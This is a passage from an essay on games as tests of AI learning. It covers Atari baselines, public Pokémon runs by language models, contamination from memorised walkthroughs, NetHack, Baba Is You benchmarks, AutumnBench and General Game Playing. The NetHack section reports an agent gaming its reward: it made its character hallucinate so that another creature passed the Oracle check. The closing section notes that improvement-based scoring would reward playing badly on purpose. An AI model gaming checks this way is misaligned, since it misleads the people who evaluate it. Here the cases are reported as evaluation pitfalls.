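The fixed list of Atari games was a drawback even for blank-slate learners. Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues (2018) argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* that a test of general ability needs games for which nobody has optimised the program, and therefore a way to keep making new ones. The game-writing system they used was built for this purpose. Bellemare and colleagues had suggested moving to newer consoles once programs mastered Atari, which would add more games, but equally famous ones. Players have written about and filmed such games for decades, and one of the systems in Salimans and Chen's table of earlier results learned *Montezuma's Revenge* by watching YouTube videos. A pretrained model may have been trained on the same kind of material.

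The separation between tuning games and test games also weakened. Mnih and colleagues chose DQN's settings by trying them on five games, then included those five in the total of 49. DQN reached human level on four of the five, so excluding them lowers its share of games at human level only from 59% to 57% (25 of 44). Repeated use of the same games over a decade is harder to correct for. Researchers keep methods largely because they raise scores on these games, and Atari 100k has no unseen games on which to check them.

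DQN's designers built some of their knowledge of the Atari 2600 into the program. The console can draw only a few objects at once, so some games show certain objects only on alternate frames. Mnih and colleagues merged each frame with the one before it so that these objects would stay visible. They also used the game's count of remaining lives to mark the end of an episode in training, which gave the program a hint that losing a life matters. They declared most of this as "minimal prior knowledge". It is little compared with what a person brings to a game, but a newcomer to the console would have had to work it out.

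The human side of the comparison is no more stable. Lake and colleagues thought the professional tester had probably played some of the 49 games before, and a professional tester would know the conventions of arcade games anyway. The tester's scores also vary between papers. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) cites the 2015 study for its human scores but gives 12.1 for *Boxing*, where the reprint of the 2015 results has 4.3. Using the higher figure cuts DQN's human-normalized score on that game from 1,707% to about 600%. Playing conditions also matter. For *Atari-HEAD* (2019), a collection of recorded human play, the researchers paused the game to give people time to think, and their players matched or beat the world records on eight games.

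A program's human-normalised score can depend heavily on which human player it is compared with. The 2012 study used a beginner who had never played an Atari 2600 game, which is closer to a first exposure than anything the later studies used. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the beginner averaged 156 points, random play 108 and the best learning program of the time 665. That program's human-normalised score is 1,160% when measured against the beginner, but about 3% when measured against the 2015 tester, who scored 20,182.

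## Pokémon and other games with stories, genres and walkthroughs

A beginner can judge progress in most Atari games by watching the score, but *Pokémon Red*, a Game Boy game from 1996, has none. The player controls a child who catches creatures, trains them to fight, wins a badge from each of eight gym leaders and finally challenges the champion of the Pokémon League. Although the game gives no list of steps, a person who has played similar games talks to everyone in a new town, heals the team before facing a gym leader, takes an item to whoever wanted it, and expects the rival from the opening scene to return.

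Some of these habits are genre conventions. In the Silph Co. office tower, locked doors open only with a Card Key, which lies on one of the tower's floors. Experienced players pick up every object they see, so they don't have to work out in advance that this one matters.

Others are narrative tropes that people know from books and films as well as games. The rival starts by choosing whichever creature has the advantage over the player's, keeps returning with a stronger team, and is the last opponent in the game. Someone who knew these tropes could predict this without ever having used a Game Boy.

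The other clues in Pokémon are in plain language. For example, the guards at the gates of Saffron City say they are thirsty, so a player who can read the sentence knows roughly what to bring them.

The essay *video games > IQ tests* proposes commercial games as a measure of intelligence. A commenter objected that games have a "shared language" that frequent players bring to each new game. The commenter knew very intelligent people who did worse at new games because their parents had not let them play as children. A human baseline for a story game therefore depends on how many other games the testers have played.

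### What the models have read

Language models can learn these conventions from text, and for a famous game they can learn the answers too. Fans have published walkthroughs, maps and type charts, which show which kinds of creature are strong against others. Ashok and colleagues tested models' memory of such material with 100 questions for each of four Pokémon games, covering only facts that a player needs in order to progress. They asked each question separately, and the models had no web search.

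GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered all 200 questions on the official games *Red* and *Crystal*, but only 29 in 100 on each of the fan-made games *Brown* and *Prism*. Claude Opus 5 scored 97 on *Red* and 93 on *Crystal*, but 8 on *Brown* and 16 on *Prism*. The gap between the best and worst of the four models was about 40 points on the official games and 17 on the fan-made ones, so a ranking of models on a famous game may partly reflect how well they memorised it. The comparison is imperfect because the *Brown* questions came from a first-hand playthrough and the rest from walkthroughs. Models can also earn a few points by guessing, for example on a *Prism* question about what the player must collect to light a fireplace.

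Memorised knowledge also appears during play. *TALES* (2025), a collection of text adventures, quotes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in *Zork I*, where the model planned how to protect itself from a "grue", a monster the game had not yet mentioned.

Prior knowledge of Pokémon can save days of play. In March 2025, GamesRadar+'s *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red* described Claude spending dozens of hours trying to leave Cerulean City, then jumping off a ledge that put it back in the town. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a May 2026 account of the Claude runs, the first Gemini run got much further than Claude had because the model remembered that the way out was past a tree on the city's east side. Memory can also mislead. The same essay reports that every model at first mistakes Cerulean's blue-roofed Pokémon Center, where creatures heal, for a shop, because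 in later games shops have blue roofs and Pokémon Centers have red ones.

### The public runs

Anthropic's David Hershey built *Claude Plays Pokémon*, which has shown successive Claude models playing *Pokémon Red* on the streaming site Twitch since early 2025. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, set up a similar stream for Google's Gemini in March 2025, and a third stream showed OpenAI's models. Each project used a different harness.

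| Model | Game | What the harness supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | *Red* | Screenshots, text read from the game's memory, a navigation tool | Near the third gym after about 35,000 actions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | *Blue* | Text description of the screen, minimap, tile data, helper agents for routes and boulder puzzles | Finished in 813 hours |
| o3, 2025 | *Red* | More help than Claude received | Finished in 18,184 steps |
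| GPT-5, August 2025 | *Red* | More help than Claude received | Finished in 6,470 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | *Red* | Screenshots with walkable tiles marked and objects labelled, notes | Stuck near the end after about 200,000 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | *Red* | Much the same | Same place in about 30,000 steps, then stuck for months |
| Claude Opus 4.7, May 2026 | *Red* | Much the same, plus a zoom tool and saved screenshots | Finished |
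| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | *FireRed* | Screenshots only | Finished |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, by July 2026 | *FireRed* | Screenshots only | Finished |

The hours and steps are not directly comparable across runs. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) explains that Zhang kept changing the harness during the first run, as difficulties arose. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* gives the two OpenAI step counts, but a step in these projects is usually one round of reasoning, which can include several button presses. Opus 4.7 could queue longer sequences of button presses than earlier Claude models, and one viewer of the stream suspected that it pressed more buttons than Opus 4.6 to get equally far. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up* argues that Claude's project is a better test of the model itself, because the other projects gave their models much more help.

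Comparisons within one project are more reliable than comparisons across projects. Zhang compared two Gemini models on *Pokémon Crystal*, and Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 3 Pro won all 16 badges and beat the hidden final opponent. Gemini 2.5 Pro won four badges.

Claude got stuck where it needed kinds of knowledge that a walkthrough does not supply. Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in Silph Co., more than it had taken to reach that point in the game. It had concluded that items on the floor were worthless. It rarely noticed the Card Key, and when it did, it often mistook it for an unimportant character. So it lacked, or failed to apply, the convention that items on the floor are worth picking up, which children learn in their first hour with such a game. It then needed 112,000 steps for a mansion where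 switches open and close barriers, because it couldn't keep track of which switch did what.

In Victory Road, the cave before the final battles, the player has to push boulders onto floor switches. Opus 4.5 did not see the switches. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach, but stalled on the later ones. A viewer who had followed the run thought it did see the odd-looking tile but dismissed it as decoration, which would make this a failure of reasoning as well as vision. Opus 4.7 recognised the switches without using the new zoom tool, and finished the game.

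A month later Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 had finished *FireRed*, a 2004 remake of *Red*, from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) states that GPT-5.6 Sol has also beaten *FireRed* with a vision-only harness. Ashok and colleagues attributed the earlier completions to harnesses that read the game's memory, but these two runs did not use such harnesses. Ashok and colleagues tested smaller models, and the best of them, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49% of 500 short tasks in ten Game Boy games.

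By late 2026 the leading models can finish a well-documented game, and interest has shifted to cost and to less capable systems. In September, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reported a cost of $571 for finishing *Portal*, a first-person puzzle game. The same month, *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) described a program that is not a language model and that finished the game in under a week by picking from lists of options. Claude Opus 5 coached it when it got stuck, so the run still involved a model that had probably read the guides.

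### An errand 141 turns early

Anthropic published no code, step count or cost for its *FireRed* run. Qingze Hu tried to reproduce it with a harness of about 800 lines, described in the July 2026 blog post *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. On each turn Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and its only tool pressed buttons. Every 20 turns the model summarised the history and the harness discarded the rest. The game kept running while the model generated each response. The game's text was in Chinese because Hu used a fan translation.

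Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. Hu stopped the run at 2,000 turns and estimated that finishing the game would take tens of thousands of turns and a few thousand dollars.

Hu then read the model's reasoning. The game's first errand is to collect Oak's Parcel from a shop in the next city and take it to Professor Oak. The model wrote the whole errand into its notes at turn 78, including the item's name, the city and the reward, but the shop clerk didn't hand over the parcel until turn 219. The model also correctly predicted which creature the rival would choose. All the on-screen text was in Chinese, but the notes and reasoning used the official English names, including "Viridian" 304 times.

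The model had been told, in capital letters, not to rely on memorised knowledge of Pokémon. It complied in a sense, treating its memories as guesses until the screen confirmed them. But it can't choose not to recognise a scene it has read about, and a harness that hides the game's memory doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

Fable 5 did learn some of its play from what it saw on the screen. It bumped into a ledge, searched along it for a gap, and wrote down that ledges can be crossed only downwards. It did not try to cross one upwards again.

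### The same model on a game without a guide

In the follow-up, *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu kept the model, the harness and the limit of 2,000 turns, but changed the game to *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made reworking of *FireRed* whose translation appeared in January 2026. The player is a recruit to the villains' organisation, and the story and most of the map are new.

| In 2,000 turns | *FireRed* | *Team Rocket Edition* |
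|---|---|---|
| Progress, as time a person would need | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Text the model generated | 513,000 tokens | 921,000 tokens |
| Uses of the word "blocked" in its reasoning | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated conversations | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |

The model made about a third of the progress and used nearly twice as much reasoning. It updated its notes as often as before and was not simply repeating the same button presses, so it seems to have progressed less because it did not know where to go. At turn 1,570 it received a side quest about a chef and noted that the chef was in the Pokémon Center on its island. It had stood in front of that building nearly five hours earlier, but it did not make the connection and walked back to its base.

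Hu points out that the first maze in the fan-made game is much harder than the first town in *FireRed*. Measuring progress in human playing time partly corrects for this, because a harder maze also slows people down, but the times are Hu's estimates and there was only one run of each game. The fan-made game also kept much that the model could use, including the controls, the battle system and most of the creatures. Fable 5 even recalled that its base was a warehouse from the official game. The comparison therefore estimates the value of a walkthrough, not of prior knowledge as a whole.

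The model did learn from the new game. It worked out that light blue water was passable and dark blue water was not. It also taught a creature called Sentret to swim, without remarking that this is impossible in the official games.

In Hu's tests, Fable 5 tried *Crystal* three times and never got past the first stretch of road, which Hu attributes to a vaguer memory of that region. Memory may not be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5, a related model, answered 93% of Ashok and colleagues' questions on *Crystal*, and the game's graphics are older and coarser than those of *FireRed*. In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (2026), Hu found that the model remembered the region in *Sapphire* as completely as the one in *FireRed*, and played it faster than *FireRed*.

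As the next step, Hu proposed a cleaner experiment that would shuffle the map of *FireRed* itself. The pictures, creatures and rules would stay the same, but a player following the remembered route would go the wrong way.

Changing only the names is a weaker check. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised noughts and crosses by replacing X and O with B and W and omitting the game's name. Models played about as well as before, and their reasoning often showed that they had recognised the game from its rules. With a small game, one cannot tell whether a model remembered the strategy or worked it out.

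Names matter more when a model can recall a game's script. *Ace Attorney* is a courtroom game in which a defence lawyer looks for contradictions in testimony, and fans have published transcripts of it. For *lmgame-Bench* (2025), researchers compared models' output with those transcripts and found that models with closer matches scored higher. When the researchers masked the names, paraphrased the text and required the models to reason, this correlation disappeared, and the ranking followed the quality of the reasoning instead.

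The fan-made games that Ashok and colleagues chose change more than names. *Pokémon Brown* has new towns and routes, and adds a "Wood" type that changes which attacks work on which creatures, so a memorised type chart is partly wrong. Their agent failed to leave the first town in *Brown*, which is consistent with Hu's result, though it started with the knowledge that the aim was to win eight badges and become champion. Remembering the plot did not guarantee progress in *Red* either. After fetching Oak's Parcel and returning to the laboratory, the agent forgot that it already had a first Pokémon and kept trying to choose another.

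Ashok and colleagues also tried to replace the missing guides with ones that a model wrote. A program explored each game in search of novelty, and the model wrote advice from the most surprising clips. Success on short tasks rose from 72% to 88% in one *Bomberman* game, but the average over all ten games rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%, and the results for *Crystal* got worse.

### NetHack

A Pokémon walkthrough works because every copy of the game has the same map. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes *NetHack* (1987) as a game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters and traps, manages health and hunger, and tries to bring back an amulet from the bottom. The computer generates a new dungeon for each game, so nobody can write down the route in advance.

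Players can write down the rules of *NetHack*, and there are a great many. Touching a dead cockatrice with bare hands turns the character to stone, and death ends the game for good. Writing "Elbereth", a name from Tolkien, in the dust frightens most monsters away. Few people would discover such rules soon enough on their own, so players depend on a community wiki. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that *NetHack* is known for taking people years to master without guides.

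A model that has read the wiki knows the rules but still has to recognise when one applies, on a map it has never seen. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) gives scores for 14 models with no practice at the game. The newest OpenAI model it covers is GPT-5, which is well behind the current ones. When GPT-5 could use ready-made code routines that carry out several moves at once, it averaged 4.64% on a measure of progress through the game and reached the sixth dungeon level in 54% of its games. When it had to choose every key press itself, it averaged 1.78%, never reached that level, and cost about $50 a game instead of $6. The smaller GPT-OSS-120B scored 2.88% with the routines.

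Much of the difficulty is therefore in carrying out long sequences of small moves, and a test that allows only single key presses may measure this skill more than knowledge or learning. However, the low scores come from one attempt at each dungeon, and a human beginner without the wiki would also die early.

A *NetHack* score can also overstate an agent's ability. *AI Finds A Way* describes a 2024 case in which researchers trained an agent to reach the Oracle, a character who sells advice. The agent was credited with success 40% of the time, far more often than earlier agents. It had learned to take a drug that made its character hallucinate, so that another creature appeared as the Oracle. The scoring code checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the character.

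### What finishing a game is evidence of

Hershey told Engadget, for *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, that he wanted to understand how Claude copes with very long tasks. He was not trying to test learning from nothing. Pokémon is a good test of long tasks because it takes a model thousands of decisions, most of which it can no longer see when it makes the next one, and a model that keeps bad notes does poorly. According to Anthropic figures cited by Hu, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was stuck in the second town after 14,000 steps, with 31 files of notes, two of them near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten organised files and three badges.

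In ordinary work, it isn't cheating to use what one has read. An engineer who remembers the manual is more useful than one who has to rediscover its contents. A model that plays well from a memorised guide also has to match that guide to what is on the screen. In NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, says the first difficulty is understanding what the pixels mean. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* adds that the models clearly had little or no stored knowledge of how to solve the individual puzzles, where they spent most of their time.

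These are good reasons to run the test, but they also limit what a completion means. Finishing *FireRed* from screenshots shows that a model can read the screen, keep useful notes and pursue a goal over many thousands of moves. It is little evidence of how the same model would do where it had to discover the goal and the route, and by Hu's figures it would do about three times worse. A completion also doesn't measure efficiency unless someone counts the moves, because a player who wanders for long enough will eventually reach the next event by chance, which is roughly how Opus 4.5 found its way out of Silph Co.

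A memorised route is less useful in games with random layouts. In *Slay the Spire*, the player builds a deck of cards while climbing a tower whose rooms and rewards change each time. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that leading models could barely win a few months earlier but now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. The models may still know published advice on which cards are strong.

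OpenAI also points to a win by GPT-5.6 Sol in a randomised daily challenge of *Slay the Spire 2*. The game came out after the model's training cutoff, so the training data could not have included a guide to it. The data could have included years of discussion of the first game, though, which would give the model the same kind of head start as a human fan of the series.

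## Baba Is You and other puzzle games proposed as cleaner tests

Familiarity with plots and genre conventions gives experienced players and models trained on large amounts of text a head start in games like *Pokémon*. Some researchers therefore prefer abstract puzzle games, which have no story to remember and depend little on reflexes. Players learn what the pieces do by moving them, can think as long as they need before each move, and either clear a level or do not.

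The developer's diary *Baba is Eval* (2025) proposed *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player rewrites the rules, as a cleaner test. It argued that the reasoning steps in the game have little in common with those in other tests, and that counting turns gives a finer measure than counting wins. It also compared the game with ARC-AGI-3, noting that *Baba Is You* already existed while ARC-AGI-3 was still in preparation.

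### One level, step by step

In Baba Is You, the player moves a small white creature called Baba around a grid. Some squares hold objects such as walls, rocks and flags. Others hold tiles with words on them, and three tiles that line up as a sentence make a rule. While the tiles WALL, IS and STOP are lined up, Baba can't walk through walls. Baba can push the word tiles, so the player can cancel a rule by pushing one of its tiles out of line, or make a new rule by lining up a sentence. BABA IS YOU, the rule that puts Baba under the player's control, is also made of tiles.

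Migdał and Grabowski, in *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, describe the game's second level, "Where do I go?":

1. Baba starts inside a ring of wall, and the tiles WALL IS STOP are in line.
2. The player pushes one of those tiles aside. The wall stays on the screen, but Baba can now walk through it.
3. No rule yet defines a way to win, so the player lines up FLAG IS WIN.
4. Baba walks onto the flag, and the level ends.

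A player can also line up WALL IS WIN and touch the wall. The next level keeps the layout but swaps the objects, so that flags form the barrier. *Baba is Agent* (2026), which describes tests of models on the opening levels, reports that the player can win there only by making the barrier the winning object and touching it.

In harder levels, the player must change which object they control. *Baba Is AI* (Cloos, Jens and colleagues, 2024), an academic test based on the game, includes a level where Baba can't leave the room because the WALL IS STOP tiles sit in a corner, where the player can't push them out of line. The solution is to break BABA IS YOU and make KEY IS YOU. The player then controls a key on the far side of the wall, uses it to line up DOOR IS WIN, and moves the key to the door.

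### What still leaks in

The word tiles in *Baba Is You* are in English. A later level surrounds the goal with lava and uses the words HOT and MELT. Anyone who reads English will guess that a creature that melts can't safely touch something hot, but other players have to find out by losing. *Exercise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks people who have never played the game to plan a whole level before making a move. It tells them that they already have information about the goal, from other games or from life. If a newcomer can make such a plan, part of the solution comes from prior knowledge.

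Players also expect walls to block them. In the last of the eight opening levels, the walls appear to enclose the area but do nothing, and the grass is the real barrier.

Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Code over Words*, measured how much such expectations interfere. They generated levels whose rules agree with common sense (WALL IS STOP), contradict it (LAVA IS SAFE), or change partway through. People who had watched a tutorial video solved 96%, 82% and 78% of these levels, respectively. Gemini 3 Pro, choosing its moves directly, solved 62%, 13% and 10%.

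Xu and colleagues argued that larger models can be worse at following rules that conflict with their learned associations, because they hold those associations more firmly. They compared the probabilities a model gave to a continuation that followed the rule and one that followed habit. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 favoured habit more than the 8-billion version did, but it favoured the rule when the same rules were written as program code. In actual play, however, the larger of the study's two Qwen models solved more levels than the smaller one on all three kinds of level, under every prompting method.

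Published walkthroughs can also give models prior knowledge of the game. *Baba is Eval* identifies published solutions, in text and pictures, as the main obstacle to a serious test, and suggests using levels made by players, most of which have no solution online. To check their own results, Migdał and Grabowski had Claude Fable 5 search the records of 522 winning runs for memorised solutions. The prompts never named the game, but models recognised it from the board. Only one winning run included a recalled walkthrough, and it was for the wrong level. Gemini 3.5 Flash, stuck on "Jelly Throne", misidentified it as "Prison" and tried that level's solution, which failed.

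This is good evidence that models did not win by reciting answers, though such a search finds only what a model writes down. Knowing the game's mechanics did help. The same Gemini model recalled that making an object both YOU and WIN wins the level immediately, which a human beginner has to discover. Player-made levels would not remove that advantage. When a model has already learned what each word does, the game tests planning more than learning.

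### From one level to fourteen of fifteen

Early tests gave the player nearly all the information about the game. Cloos and colleagues gave each model a picture of the board, the rules and ten worked examples, then asked for a plan made of steps such as "break this rule" and "go to the door". GPT-4o got a perfect score on the four easiest kinds of level, where it only had to name the right object. On the hardest levels, which required changing rules, all three models scored between 15% and 20%. *From Code to Play* (2024), where models wrote programs to play ten levels, also found that models could usually follow existing rules but struggled to create or destroy them.

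Some of these failures had more to do with spatial reasoning than with understanding the rules. In *Orak* (2025), a collection of video games for testing models, the weaker models typically broke WALL IS STOP on an early level and got no further. Some planned to build FLAG IS WIN in a sensible place but did not account for how pushing works. In *Baba is Eval*, Claude 4 could reliably finish only the first level, which is solved by pressing "right" eight times.

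| Test | What the model receives | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloos and colleagues, 2024 | Picture, rules, ten solved examples | 20% of plans correct on the hardest levels |
| *Baba is Eval*, July 2025 | Text grid, help on the rules | First level only |
| *Baba is Agent*, May 2026 | Text grid, list of active rules, route finder | All 8 opening levels (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Migdał and Grabowski's benchmark, August 2026 | Text board, undo, restart | 14 of the next 15 levels (four models) |

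Migdał and Grabowski built their benchmark, BabaIsBench, by extracting the levels and logic from the real game and putting the puzzles in a text format. A model can make moves, undo them, or restart. The newest scores are in *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro* (Migdał, 2026). Five models won all three attempts at each of the eight opening levels. On the second stage, the Lake, with one attempt per level, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved 14 of 15. No model solved the bonus level "Sunken Temple".

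Progress was very fast, from one level to nearly two complete stages in 13 months. Both stages come early in the game, so these scores do not show that a model could finish it.

For a human comparison, Migdał and Grabowski timed a Twitch streamer who played the Lake live on the day the game came out, when no walkthroughs existed. He solved most levels in under three minutes, beat "Sunken Temple", and was about four times as fast as Fable 5 and 13 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. He is only one player, and as a streamer he is hardly a novice. He also carried over what he learned from earlier levels, while the models started every level afresh. Migdał and Grabowski concede that this is a bit unfair to the models.

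Elapsed time also depends on how fast a company's servers respond, and it does not show how many moves a player needed. The benchmark reports levels solved, time and cost, but not the move count, which *Baba is Eval* described as one of the game's attractions.

On the opening levels, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 111 exchanges with the game per attempt, while Fable 5 averaged 6. Some Claude runs tried to solve the puzzle entirely in reasoning, without making a move, so they could learn nothing from the game beyond its opening screen. The only Lake level that Fable 5 lost in the first round of tests ended this way, when it ran out of its allowance of reasoning text.

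### Virtual Tools

Words are the main way human cultural knowledge enters *Baba Is You*, but the Virtual Tools game has no words on its boards. *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (2019) introduced the game to study how people solve physical problems. Each of its 20 levels is a small two-dimensional scene with a red object and a green region. The player chooses one of three shapes, called "tools", and places it in the scene. Objects then move under gravity, and the player wins if the red object ends up in the green region. Otherwise, the player tries again.

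The player needs to be told the goal, but otherwise needs only everyday physics, such as knowing that things fall, roll and tip over. The levels share the same physics, but no single strategy works for all of them. People learned them within a few tries, sometimes through a sudden insight and sometimes by gradually adjusting a placement.

An untrained program's low score could reflect its lack of physics knowledge as well as slow learning, as in Dubey and colleagues' robot game. Some people may also have played the mobile physics games that inspired the design.

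The survey *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) found that cognitive scientists and machine-learning researchers had cited the game about equally, but that nobody had yet proposed a machine-learning solution. The method in the original study was meant to model human behaviour, not to achieve the highest score.

### AutumnBench

Winning a puzzle does not prove that the player understood it, since a lucky sequence of moves also wins. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, therefore separated exploring a game from being tested on it. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, contains 43 small grid worlds made of coloured squares. The player first explores a world with no goal and no score, and can restart it at any time. When ready, the player takes one of three tests:

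- In the prediction test, the player watches a sequence with parts hidden and picks what belongs in the last frame from six options.
- In the planning test, the player has to bring part of the grid into a given pattern, without restarting.
- In the change test, one of the world's rules changes while the player is using it, and the player has to report the moment when it happened. A late report earns partial credit and a premature one earns nothing.

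The change test is the most unusual of the three because only a player who has learned a rule can notice that it no longer holds.

The researchers compared 517 people, recruited online, with five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human score was higher than every model's in every world and on all three kinds of test. The way people explored may partly explain the difference. Of the distinct actions that people used, an eighth were restarts and another eighth were pauses to watch what the world did by itself. For every model, the two together made up less than 7%. Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a restart, people also tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as an experimenter does when changing one thing at a time. Warrier and colleagues suggest that people use restarts to test hypotheses, but note that they have shown only an association.

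In the prediction test, models also sometimes identified that a sequence contradicted the rules they had worked out, but still answered using those rules.

The size of the human lead is less certain than its direction. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the "human" score is the 80th-percentile result. Warrier and colleagues chose the 80th percentile because many online participants make little effort. But the prediction and planning tests are scored either 0 or 1, so the "human" score is perfect even on a problem that only five of the 20 people solved. Each model had a single attempt. The models have also been superseded, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

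The worlds still contain some human culture. Some resemble Atari games, and one is Nim, an old game of taking objects from piles, and its winning strategy is in many mathematics books. Warrier and colleagues keep some of their problems private, which protects those problems from contamination, but a player can still use what it already knows about Nim.

### Sliding cars and loose screws

Familiar puzzle types can still test a player on unfamiliar boards. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) chose six for *LongPuzzleBench*, including *Rush Hour*, in which the player slides vehicles out of the way. They chose these puzzles because an early move can determine whether the puzzle is still solvable much later, and because none of them requires quick reactions. In two of the six games, a legal move can make the level unsolvable without any message. The player gets a one-sentence instruction to complete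 all the levels, and plays through screenshots and clicks.

A single human player completed all 16 sets of levels, and GPT-6 Astra had a weighted score of 91.7%. Seven of the ten general-purpose models completed nothing above medium difficulty. When models reached a dead end, they mostly mistook rejected moves for missed clicks. The human player also reached dead ends, in 52 of 69 attempts at levels of the screw-removing game, but recognised the problem and started again.

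The strongest objection to using such puzzles as tests of learning is that a low score is weak evidence that a model failed to learn the game. In the researchers' own experiments, telling the models the rules improved their knowledge of the rules much more than it improved their scores, so the main obstacle was planning ahead.

Puzzles with exact rules also suit computer search. When Zhang and colleagues let the models write code, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 71% to 88%. Only 8.5% of its steps were ordinary looking and clicking. In most of the others it used code to work on the puzzle, for example by copying the board into a program that searched for a solution. That is a sensible way to solve a puzzle, but it replaces the trial and error that the test's designers wanted to observe.

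## Games generated from a rule language

Puzzle collections and Atari's catalogue contain a fixed set of games, so developers can tune their programs to them and models can be trained on text about them. Some researchers have tried to avoid this by writing games in a formal language. If a program can play any game in the language, testers can write new games for it after its developers have finished work. What such a test measures depends on whether the program is given the rules and on which games are easy to write in the language.

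### Programs that received the rules

This idea grew into a field of research, General Game Playing, around a competition that Stanford University organised. It ran every year from 2005 to 2016, according to *Regular Games* (2025). *The International General Game Playing Competition* (Genesereth and Björnsson, 2013) describes the goal as systems that learn to play many games skilfully from only a description of the rules. At the start of a match, a server sent the rules to each program, which had a set number of seconds to study them and then a time limit for each move, with no human help.

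The organisers wrote the rules as statements of logic in the Game Description Language (GDL). In noughts and crosses, for example, one statement allows a player to mark a blank cell on their turn. *Experimental Studies in General Game Playing* (2020) points out that GDL describes games in "a very knowledge-free way". The language has no built-in idea of a board, a piece or a line. Any fact that no rule renews becomes false on the next turn, so a separate rule has to state that a marked cell keeps its mark.

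The programs were good at using this information. *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026) reports that ClunePlayer, which won in 2005, used the rules to derive a formula for judging positions. Many others used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates continuations of the game and prefers the moves that turn out well. The method needs no experience of the game, because the complete rules are enough to simulate it.

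Some language models can now work out the result of a move by reading a game's rules. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) gave four models the rules of 35 games written in Game Description Language (GDL) and asked them to predict the position after a given move. Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, predicted the position exactly in more than 95% of cases on average, compared with 31% for Llama 3.3 70B.

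People also learn a lot from rules before they make a move. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, created 121 two-player strategy games by varying noughts and crosses. The boards differed in size and shape, and in some games a player who completed a line lost. In one experiment, 238 people read the rules, looked at an empty board and estimated how likely a draw was, and how likely the first player was to win if there was no draw.

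A simple model predicted these estimates closely. It simulates about six quick games in which each side looks only one move ahead, trying to extend its own line or block the other's. It accounted for 81% of the variation in people's average judgments, about as much as one half of the participants' answers accounted for in the other half's. A model that searched about five moves deep accounted for 65%, and Monte Carlo tree search for 60%. People's judgments also agreed fairly well with the results of perfect play, which accounted for 62% of the variation in the 78 games for which the researchers could calculate them.

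A person who knows the rules of a new game has begun learning to play it by the first move. The human players also had a head start because every game involved placing a piece in an empty cell, which anyone who has played noughts and crosses understands.

### A score averaged over many games

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, objected that Stanford's competition favoured reasoning over learning, because the programs received a complete description of each game. They proposed drawing games at random from a rule language, letting an agent learn each one by acting and observing, and averaging its results. They started from a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores an agent π over all computable environments:

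$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu(\pi)$$

Here *V* is the agent's expected total reward in the environment μ, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

Like Chollet's formula, this score depends on shortest programs, so nobody can compute it. It also ignores how long an agent takes to think. Schaul and colleagues limited the environments to games that always end and have a bounded score. For *K* they substituted a quantity that a tester can calculate:

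$$K(\mu) = l(\mu) + \log \tau(\mu)$$

The first term is the length of the game's description in the chosen language, and the second is the logarithm of the computing time needed to run it. A tester draws games with probability proportional to 2<sup>−K</sup>, so that short, quick games come up more often, and takes the plain average of the agent's scores. The estimate improves with every game, and the tester can stop at any time.

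Schaul and colleagues also split the agent's time on each game into a learning phase, in which rewards do not count, and an evaluation phase. The agent decides when to switch and cannot switch back. The split avoids two problems with other scoring methods. Averaging over all attempts would penalize exploration, and scoring improvement would mean an agent could gain by playing badly on purpose at first.

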